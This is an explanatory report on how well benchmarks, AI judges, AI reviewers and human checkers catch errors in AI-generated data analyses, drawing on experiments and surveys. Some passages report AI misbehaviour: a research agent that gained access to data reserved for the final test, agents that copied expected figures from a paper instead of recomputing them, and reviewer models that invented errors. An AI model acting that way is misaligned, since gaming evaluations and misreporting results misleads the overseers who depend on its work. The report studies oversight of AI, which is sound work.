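The agent CHESS's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent after the benchmark was corrected, largely because the original had marked its correct queries wrong. In several cases the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT and so counted duplicates. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two marks after the correction because it had made the same mistake, which the original benchmark had marked as correct.

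Wrong queries can also return the right result by luck. One question asks for the slowest lap in a race, and the database stores lap times as text. A query that sorts them as text treats an eleven-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one, but no lap in the original data exposed this fault. Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over eleven minutes to expose it. Organisations can add similar records to their own test data.

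The exact ranks in the table are uncertain. With 100 questions, a score of around 60 per cent has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so agents with similar scores could swap places by chance. The 52.8 per cent also includes ambiguous questions, which don't always change a mark. *MCI-SQL* (2026), a paper on a query-writing system, corrected reference queries only if doing so changed the result. It corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, or 27 per cent. Some benchmarks are much more reliable. *D3-Gym* (2026) revised 12 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, and most results moved by only one or two solved tasks.

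The 96.7 per cent score on Spider 2.0-Snow mentioned earlier is also worth treating with some caution. The benchmark's team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the error rate they found may no longer apply. But until someone audits the new version, a near-perfect score shows only that a system's answers match the benchmark's reference answers, which may still contain errors.

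### How an LLM judge marks an analysis

Many analyses have no single correct answer, so developers use another model to grade them. This model, called an LLM judge, receives the request, the report and sometimes the code, along with instructions on what to look for. It usually writes out its reasoning, then gives a score or picks the better of two analyses.

Grading is fairly mechanical when there is a ground truth. In *StateGuard* (2026), a study of agents on long analyses, the judge checks whether a response contains the required values, and numbers normally have to match exactly. Without a ground truth, the judge has to infer quality from what it can see, and irrelevant features can influence it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge both text and images. Some changed which of two answers they preferred when the order was reversed. They also tended to prefer a wordier version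 of the same answer and to give their own answers higher marks.

AI graders' biases vary between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant favouritism towards a judge's own model family.

A tester can check for each bias. If swapping the order of two reports changes the verdict, the verdict is unreliable. If padding a report with empty sentences raises its mark, the judge is rewarding length. The tester can also have a second judge from another provider mark the same work, as in the Toronto study.

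A judge could pass all these tests and still be unable to recognise a wrong analysis. Finding out requires comparing its verdicts with those of experts, but a simple agreement rate can mislead. If 90 of 100 analyses are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the ten wrong ones. It is better to measure the catch rate (the share of wrong analyses the judge detects) and, separately, the share of correct analyses it wrongly flags.

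Experts also disagree. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target and reports how far the human annotators agreed, where available. An organisation can measure this agreement by having two people mark some of the analyses independently. If they agree on 80 per cent of cases, an AI judge that agrees with each of them 78 per cent of the time is doing about as well as can be expected.

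Pisupati and colleagues ran a test of this kind on data science work. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed the errors that LLM judges had flagged in 40 runs of an agent on DA-Code.

| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step, right reason | Right step, wrong reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 55 | 33 (60%) | 15 | 7 |
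| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 28 | 14 (50%) | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 44 | 19 (43%) | 15 | 10 |

A flag with the wrong reason still marks a real error, but it may send a reviewer looking for the wrong problem. The data scientists reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so the share of all errors the judges caught is unknown. However, GPT-OSS at high effort correctly explained 33 errors and Qwen3 only 19, so Qwen3 must have missed or misexplained at least 14. The samples were small, and current judges would probably do better than these fairly old open models.

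### What people and AI judges prefer

*DSArena*, the human-preference ranking mentioned earlier, relies on users' judgements instead of an answer key. Users submit their own question and data, two models analyse them, and the user picks the better result before learning the models' names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5 per cent of its comparisons. When users gave reasons, the most common were that the winner was more complete (61 per cent) and more accurate (48 per cent).

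The researchers then showed 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges. Each judge agreed with the user's vote 66 or 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Each pair had only one human vote, so it isn't clear how often two users would have agreed. The table shows how often people and judges chose the analysis with each feature.

| Feature | People | Average of three judges |
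|---|---|---|
| More figures | 70% | 57% |
| More pages | 69% | 58% |
| More files generated | 65% | 72% |
| More tool calls | 61% | 68% |
| Shorter running time | 37% | 31% |

People were more drawn to long, well-illustrated reports than the judges were. In their written explanations, the judges put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. However, people's preference for length may be weaker than the 500 pairs suggest. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more pages won only 50.4 per cent of the time, and the one with more figures won 57.2 per cent.

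In 37 pairs of reports, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the "more correct" report in 40.5 per cent of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 68 to 78 per cent. This doesn't show that AI judges give more weight to correctness than users do, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, and nobody checked either report against a known answer.

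Neither set of preferences measures correctness. A report that counts Birch's order twice can still please a user, who sees a clear chart, and a judge, who sees that the chart, table and text all give the South £800. Alexander's graders also took off very few marks for the planted headline error. Preference votes are more useful for choosing between correct reports, because they show which one readers find clearer.

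### AI reviewers of particular analyses

A model can look for specific errors in a report instead of grading it. The simplest way is to ask the model that did the analysis to check its own work. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, tried this on three small files. After the first answers, he told the model that the numbers were going to executives and to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. In another, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

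The model first gave the average delivery time as 2.6 days, measured from shipping to arrival. The average was 6.09 days when measured from the customer's order. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model had measured from the wrong starting point, because both figures are correct for what they measure. Both also leave out the 18 of 40 orders that had never shipped, so even the longer figure may understate how long customers wait. Three files are too few to show how often self-review fails, but a model that has misread a question can easily misread it again when checking its answer.

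Controlled studies test reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could score well partly by flagging passages indiscriminately.

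The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for data analysis because agents also leave out checks there, as in the eye study described earlier.

The agent that Jin and Zhu used for their audit did better on a narrower job. For up to 30 rounds, it queried the database to test one part of an example, then used the result to choose the next test. Experts confirmed 83 per cent of its error reports on BIRD and 89 per cent on Spider. It also found 85.7 per cent of 161 errors that an earlier human audit had reported. Access to the data probably helped a lot, since a reviewer that only reads the report can't count the rows in a table. But each example was a single question and query, much simpler than a full analysis, and people still made the final decisions.

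Problems of interpretation seem harder for AI reviewers to detect than technical ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 72 student research projects in which AI reviewers reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models appraised cancer research papers and found at most one of four errors in statistics or presentation that a human had found. Some found errors the human had missed, and two reported errors they had invented or distorted.

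Passing review doesn't show that an analysis reached the right conclusion either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing viewpoints analysed the same four questions. Three statisticians reviewed each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them. Analyses with opposite conclusions passed both human and AI review, so a reviewer's approval may mean only that the method was defensible.

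### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30 of every 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, only nine errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they miss the same errors, all 30 get through. The benefit of adding a second model therefore depends on how many of the first model's missed errors it also misses.

Litvak found that the errors caught by different systems only partly overlapped. The best system caught 71 errors on its own, and all the systems together caught 93. But a study cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, because they shared so many errors. In the earlier circuit-board case, all 13 models made the same mistake, so a second model might well have approved the first one's report.

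The way an organisation combines reviewers' findings also matters. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, which lets one good reviewer make up for the others. In a majority vote, reviewers that make the same mistake can outvote the one that found the error. Collecting every objection therefore makes more sense than counting approvals, although it gives people more false alarms to check. Using one AI to check another probably gives managers some protection, but less than two independent checks would.

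However, organisations should not assume that the person is right when a person and an AI reviewer disagree. The same survey describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86 per cent. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors.

### What to check first

A public score is good enough for drawing up a shortlist if the questions need the data and the answer key is mostly right. A buyer can test the first condition by withholding the data files and checking whether the model still answers correctly. For the second, someone who knows the subject should read a sample of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends this for queries that run but fail the automatic marking, because the answer key is often at fault. The reviewer could also read a few answers marked right, in case they were lucky. If a quarter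 of the reference answers are doubtful, a lead of a few points is very weak evidence that one system is better. The buyer should also find out which version of the benchmark the score comes from and whether the developer tuned the system to it.

Organisations should test an AI reviewer on the kind of work it will check, using a mix of correct analyses and analyses with planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests useful errors to plant, such as a figure that contradicts a table, a claim that goes beyond the results, and a reversed trend. For data analysis, the test should also include misread questions and missing checks, which reviewers seem most likely to overlook.

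Suppose the trial shows that the reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong analyses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct ones. If 20 analyses in 100 are wrong, as in the earlier example, the reviewer flags 14 wrong analyses and eight correct ones. A person then has 22 analyses to look at, and nearly two-thirds of them are wrong, so the flags are well worth reading. The other 78 still include six wrong analyses, or one in 13, and an organisation that treats the absence of a flag as approval will use all six.

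## Experiments with people who check AI analyses

In the earlier example, the reviewer caught half of the wrong analyses that reached her, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured what real checkers catch, usually by giving them work with known mistakes. The results range from less than one-fifth of the mistakes to more than four-fifths.

### How analysts check an agent's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) asked 22 professional analysts to check analyses that an AI model had produced from short written requests. The analysts could read the model's explanation and code, and could open, sort, filter or search its intermediate tables.

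The analysts often started by tracing what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, they checked whether the figures in the data made sense. The two activities overlapped, since a table can show what a line of code did and the code can explain a strange value in a table. Analysts who were comfortable with programming read the code directly, while others preferred the written explanation or went back to the original data.

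Starting with the procedure works less well when an error is silent. Gu and colleagues give the invented example of an analyst who asks how many items customers bought in November and later returned. The AI answers five, which is the number of units, but he wanted the number of different products, which is two. He reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Nothing looks wrong to him, so he has no reason to open the data. He discovers the mistake only because two colleagues did the same analysis themselves.

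*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools designed to make such assumptions easier to see. Both break a task into parts the user can edit. One shows the assumptions and code for each step in turn. The other sets out the assumptions for the whole task, then the plan, then the code. In an experiment with 18 people, users felt more in control than with an ordinary chat tool and found the AI's work easier to check and correct, but they were no more successful at the tasks and no faster.

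Both studies used tools that are now out of date, but a more recent study had a similar result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Users' opinions of a checking tool are therefore weak evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

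People checking an AI's analysis of their own data may have to work hard to see what they need. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten checked the agent's work against images, and eight had trouble following what it was doing. The agent made 75 charts and other pictures across the sessions, but none were interactive, so four of the biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer. One got a working view 24 minutes after the first attempt failed.

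The study had no answer key, so it can't show how many errors the biologists missed. But a manager who gets only a finished chart is in much the same position as the biologists.

### Marketing staff looking for flaws

Many people who ask an agent for an analysis can't read its code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such people could judge an analysis from a written explanation. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants read an AI model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at a fictional television company and listed any shortcomings they found.

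Virk and Liu took several steps to keep participants alert. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay. The researchers also corrected by hand any explanations that described the code inaccurately.

Even so, participants did not reliably catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could lead to a bad decision. Several of the flaws required no statistics to notice:

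- Asked how to increase sales, the AI chose the best level for a competitor's online advertising, which the company doesn't control.
- Asked about the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000.
- Asked why sales had sudden peaks, it didn't consider holidays.

Most participants overlooked the holidays, although seasonal sales are basic knowledge in marketing. They seem to have had trouble applying what they knew to a technical explanation. They were also worse at noticing omissions than at spotting faulty logic. AI reviewers had the same weakness in the psychology test described earlier. Some of the participants' objections were mistaken, such as a complaint that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training.

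In a second survey, 18 new participants read answers divided into clearly separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives, such as another way to measure a forecast's error. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when they saw only the steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the alternatives appeared as well, only four of nine noticed it.

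With groups this small, a gap as large as eight against four would occur by chance about one time in eight. The results also varied between tasks. People found the most flaws with alternatives on four of the eight tasks, and with steps alone on three. Where the alternatives helped, the flaws people found weren't directly related to them, so the alternatives may simply have made people think harder. Virk and Liu treat these results as early evidence.

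The second survey also had new answers, so some of the difference between the surveys may come from the answers rather than their format. The AI model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is much weaker than current models. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the participants wouldn't be any better at noticing the rest.

### Correcting figures one at a time

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a simpler task. They studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Each of 2,784 online workers in the United States saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, which the worker had to accept or reject. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating errors that real models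 had made.

The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, while the rest saw three right ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

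Having to type in the correct value made people reject fewer suggestions. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was 68 per cent with the extra typing and 66 per cent without it. Both scores are modest, since a worker who rejected every suggestion without reading it would have scored 57 per cent.

Whether the extra typing is harmful depends on how much damage a mistake does. If a wrong revenue figure does much more damage than a needless second look, an organisation should make it as easy as possible for a reviewer to raise a doubt. Reviewers might report fewer problems if a form requires them to explain and correct each one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects.

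Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a meaningful difference. The result for early errors is useful because a manager might expect people to become more careful after seeing the AI fail three times in a row. The bonus was small, though, and workers might have thought they were unlikely to get it.

Workers' attitudes mattered more. Some workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Still, the people who volunteer to review an agent's work may be the ones who like AI most, so it would be sensible to include a few sceptics.

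The type of error also made a large difference:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share that workers caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that breaks the definition given in the instructions | 31% |

The last type required workers to understand rules printed at the bottom of every screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company, not just some of its sites. Errors that break such rules resemble the scope errors that were most common in the audit of DS-STAR, so people may be worst at catching the errors that agents make most. But the experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage is based on a few examples at most.

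The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias and how much to difficult tables. Workers did worst, with only 21 per cent answering correctly, on a table where the suggestion was correct but they needed specialist knowledge to see why.

### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

A whole analysis is harder to check than a single figure. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *PNAS*, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams to check published social science papers. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and suggest two further checks on the findings. The organisers had already found errors in the papers, such as wrongly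 merged datasets, but had not made them public.

Teams in one group worked without AI, and those in another could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led group, ChatGPT did the work and people passed it the files. Under the rules, they were not to read the paper, the data or the code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
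| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found, average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims. After adjusting for differences between the teams, the researchers estimated that those with ChatGPT found about one fewer major error than those without it (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 1.7). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT didn't save time either, although AI-assisted participants in later focus groups said it had sped up their work.

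It isn't clear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT too much. However, those that sent it more messages tended to find more errors, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the human-only group's lead came from teams using Stata, a statistics program, who found far more major errors than anyone else.

For an organisation, the differences between the groups may matter less than the share of errors that each group missed. The average team missed about 85 per cent of the known errors, and the published estimates imply that the human-only teams missed roughly 78 per cent. Those teams had research training, the original code and data, and most of a working day. However, they had three tasks to finish and no reward for finding more errors, since everyone became a co-author of the trial regardless of performance. Reviewers in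 a company are often busy too, and few get a bonus for catching mistakes.

### What newer agents can do

The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its result for AI-led teams is badly out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two coding agents, which were given the data and code from 54 papers and worked through 221 tasks without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4 per cent of the tasks and got everything right in 78 per cent of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1 per cent of the tasks and got everything right in 35.8 per cent of the papers. Codex often failed because of problems such as missing software packages or file locations that existed only on the original author's computer, while Claude Code fixed all such problems.

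An agent working alone in 2026 reproduced results about as well as teams of researchers did in 2024. The benchmark contains only results that its creators had reproduced themselves, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. The organisers of the 2024 trial had also reproduced their selected results in advance, which makes the comparison fairer, although the papers and rules were different.

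*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents given only a paper's text and data, without the original code, recovered a large share of the published results.

But a reproducible result can still be wrong. If the original code counts Birch's order twice, an agent that reruns it correctly will get the same £800 for the South. High reproduction rates therefore don't show that newer agents would find more of the major errors that the 2024 teams missed.

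Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *DiscoveryAgent*. They built a research agent that saves a record of every step. A separate audit agent can search the record, trace a claim to the analysis behind it or rerun part of the work. In a test, scientists who used the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who checked by hand. The audit agent also revealed that the research agent had gained access to data reserved for the final test, so the team went back to an earlier version and repeated the affected work.

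This result is promising, and it is the opposite of the trial's, where teams with AI help found fewer major errors. The tools were very different. The audit agent was designed for checking and had a complete record to search, while the 2024 teams had a general chatbot. However, the developers tested their own system, and a large ratio can come from a low starting point. If people working by hand find two of every 100 errors, 14 times as many is only 28. An organisation considering such a tool should ask what share of errors its users catch and what share the audit agent catches alone.

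### Do experts resist wrong suggestions?

Most participants in these experiments were not checking work from their own jobs, so the results may make people look more careless than they are. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts this way.

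Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no reason to check properly. This seems plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply the results from Beck's online workers directly to a finance department. But Ziadeh and Knoche compare a small number of studies that also differed in other ways, and in many of them the user accepted or rejected a single recommendation instead of reading a long analysis.

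Some experts have also done badly on realistic work, though experience helped a lot. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

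Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). That total includes assessments in which the AI was right and those in which the pathologist had already made a mistake, so the rate must have been higher when the pathologist's first estimate was correct and the AI's advice was wrong. Even so, the contrast with the radiologists is large. One possible reason is that the pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, though the tasks and the people also differed.

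### What makes checking work

The experiments suggest that a reviewer needs to understand both the business and the method. Virk and Liu's participants knew marketing but couldn't connect it to the analysis, and Beck's workers could read a table but struggled with the definitions. A good programmer who doesn't know what the company counts as a shop sale would probably miss scope errors too. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, two people could review the work together.

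The evidence on whether extra time helps is less clear. In Beck's experiment, workers who took longer were more accurate after the researchers allowed for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer spends it on useful checks, such as counting rows, rather than on rereading the explanation.

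Reviewers also have to be willing to make the effort to check AI output. Hugie and colleagues describe a study of three hospital departments in which radiologists in only one department investigated the AI's advice and used it in their decisions. Staff in the other two, already stretched by their daily work, did not.

Reviewers need access to the data even when the agent explains its work. In an earlier experiment that Hugie and colleagues cite, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether it was right or wrong. In another, explanations reduced this overreliance when checking was worth the effort. Analysts use the tables to see what happened, because an explanation only describes what the agent meant to do. A reviewer should be able to open the original data, the code and the intermediate tables without asking the agent for them. The AI-led teams in the 2024 trial had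 to rely on ChatGPT for all of these and found the fewest errors, although it's unclear how much of this was due to the lack of access and how much to the weakness of the model.

The most practical idea is for the reviewer to make an independent estimate before seeing the agent's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that forming a view beforehand can lead to better decisions. The estimate doesn't have to be a full analysis. Before opening the report on regional sales, the manager could add up the orders herself, which would make the double-counted order from Birch easy to notice.

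A reviewer's first estimate can also be wrong. In another study of pathologists that Hugie and colleagues describe, 28 experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with their initial mistake. So agreement between the reviewer and the agent is less reassuring if both used the same faulty table or definition.

An AI that checks an analysis also needs to work independently. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on ten tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing. When the agents had only the research files, both recognised every time that the task could not be reproduced. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. An organisation that asks a second agent to recalculate a revenue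 figure should therefore not show it the first agent's answer.

In one experiment cited by Hugie and colleagues, prompts that made people think more carefully reduced their overreliance on AI, but participants gave the most effective versions the lowest ratings. A company that chooses its review process by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore end up with a less effective one.

### Testing the checker

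None of these conditions guarantees that a particular reviewer will catch a particular kind of error. Even qualified people can disagree about what counts as an error. The statisticians in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* agreed only weakly on which analyses had major errors, scoring 0.30 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. One statistician might well have passed an analysis that another rejected.

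An organisation should therefore test its reviewers as well as its model. It can give a reviewer the same mix of correct and faulty analyses as it would give an AI reviewer, hidden among her normal work. She should know that she will be tested from time to time, but not which analyses are tests. She should also have her usual tools and deadlines, because a catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to how many errors she will catch on the last day of the quarter.

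The errors should resemble those the model actually makes. A reviewer who finds every mistyped figure may still miss a wrong definition, as most of Beck's workers did, so the overall share of errors caught could hide a serious weakness.

A poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer is careless. If she catches duplicated orders only when she has the original table, the organisation should make sure she always has it. If several reviewers miss the same kind of error even with good access and enough time, their approval doesn't protect against it. The organisation then needs an automatic check for that error, or it should keep the agent away from work where it would matter.

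## Surveys, incidents and reports from organisations

An experiment can include only the mistakes its designers thought of. Organisations that use AI every day run into others, which can lose them money and damage their reputations. Surveys of managers and incident logs record some of these failures, but they don't reliably show how often AI gets an analysis wrong.

### What 847 executives told Workiva

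Workiva, which sells software for preparing financial reports, surveyed 2,272 people working in finance, risk and sustainability, 847 of them top executives. According to its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84 per cent of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and 26 per cent said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. The announcement doesn't explain how Workiva recruited the respondents.

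The 84 per cent in the title of Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* combines the 45 per cent of executives who were very confident in AI output in an annual report with the 39 per cent who were only somewhat confident. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* puts the figure for practitioners a little lower, at 76 per cent.

Accounting Today describes the executives' confidence as probably false. At least 10 per cent of executives must have both expressed confidence and reported errors, because the two groups, 84 and 26 per cent, add up to 110 per cent. But an executive who knows of one mistake among thousands of outputs can reasonably remain somewhat confident. The 26 per cent figure doesn't show how many errors each company found or how serious they were. A misspelt name in a board paper and a wrong profit figure sent to investors would both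 count.

The survey also counts an error only if an internal audit found it, and not every audit team looks for such errors. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. Suppose two firms each send ten wrong figures to their boards. One audits its AI work and finds six, so its finance chief answers yes. The other doesn't audit and answers no, so the firm with the better controls looks worse in the survey.

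Press coverage can change the meaning of a survey result too. Lagonsin (2026) wrote in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* that audits had detected the mistakes "before they reached" outsiders or board members. That would mean the companies' checks had worked, whereas Workiva's own wording means they had failed. An organisation should check the original before quoting such a figure in a business case.

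### Leaders who check one AI with another

In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reported in November on a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81 per cent of them, and 56 per cent had relied on AI findings for a major decision and later learned that the findings were wrong or misleading. Even so, leaders were using one AI to check the facts in another's output. This is better than no check, but the tests of AI reviewers described earlier suggest that the two will often miss the same errors.

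Leaders reported consequences including delayed decisions (36 per cent), customer complaints (35 per cent) and financial losses (26 per cent). Woollacott does not make clear whether these are shares of all the leaders or only of those who had made a bad decision. If the latter, about 15 per cent of all the leaders lost money (0.56 × 0.26 = 0.15). The 56 per cent includes only leaders who knew they had made a bad decision. A leader who cut a marketing budget because of a wrong regional total, and never learned that it was wrong, would have answered no.

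The people who decide how much checking to do may be the ones most inclined to trust AI. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes Charter's survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of other employees. This doesn't show that the managers were wrong, since trusting AI to add up a column is sensible. But in Beck's experiment the sceptics caught more errors, so a company probably shouldn't let the executive most enthusiastic about AI decide alone which results need a review.

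The people responsible for AI-supported decisions may also lack the knowledge to check them. PwC's *Human oversight* found that the technology department is accountable for these decisions in 63 per cent of organisations. That department can confirm that an agent runs and has access to the right database, but it may not know whether the marketing team counts online orders as shop sales. Scope errors of this kind were the most common in the audit of DS-STAR.

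IT Brief UK reports on a Harris Poll of more than 800 senior data executives for Dataiku, a company that sells AI and data software. In the UK, 85 per cent of data leaders said they would stake their job on a business decision made by an AI agent, but they risked nothing by saying so. The finding that 43 per cent had delayed or blocked an agent is more informative, because it describes what they did rather than what they said they would do.

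### Why the figures range from 26 to 80 per cent

Other surveys from 2026 found a much higher share of organisations with AI problems than Workiva did. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) covers a survey of 3,221 executives at employers with at least 1,000 staff, which the polling company Censuswide conducted for IBM. *Human by Design* (2026), from the standards body BSI, quotes a figure from BSI's own research on AI failures, and Accounting Today cites a survey by Schellman, a firm that audits companies' compliance.

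| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | An AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 80% |
| BSI | Organisations | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| Schellman | AI governance professionals | An AI-related incident or near-miss in the past two years | 65% |
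| GWI | UK business leaders | A major decision based on an AI insight that proved wrong or misleading | 56% |
| Workiva | Executives in finance, audit and sustainability | An internal audit found AI errors that had reached outsiders or the board | 26% |

IBM and Workiva seem to have asked nearly the same question, yet one figure is three times the other. The wording explains at least some of the gap. An "AI-related incident" could be a security breach or a chatbot insulting a customer, and no audit has to confirm it. IBM's respondents were also senior executives, so almost any incident they knew about had by definition reached senior leadership.

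Answers also vary with seniority. In a survey by the recruitment company La Fosse, reported by TechRound, 40 per cent of top executives said AI errors had seriously affected the business, compared with 32 per cent of entry-level staff and 11 per cent of those in between. Executives may make bigger decisions or hear about more of the company's problems, but neither explains why the figure is lowest for the middle group. This variation is a reason to be wary of any single percentage for "companies".

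None of the questions in the table is specifically about data analysis, and there is no figure from before AI for comparison. A survey by OneStream, a finance software company, gives a rough idea of how much the missing comparison matters. Albany CEO's *Companies Are Scaling AI on Data They Don't Trust, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of the executives surveyed had made a material decision in the past year using inaccurate, incomplete or outdated financial data. That is not far below GWI's 56 per cent, and GWI's question, as Woollacott words it, has no time limit. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so comparing them can't show that AI is harmless, but a large number of leaders with regrets is not evidence that AI has made decisions worse.

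### What a sponsor gains from the answer

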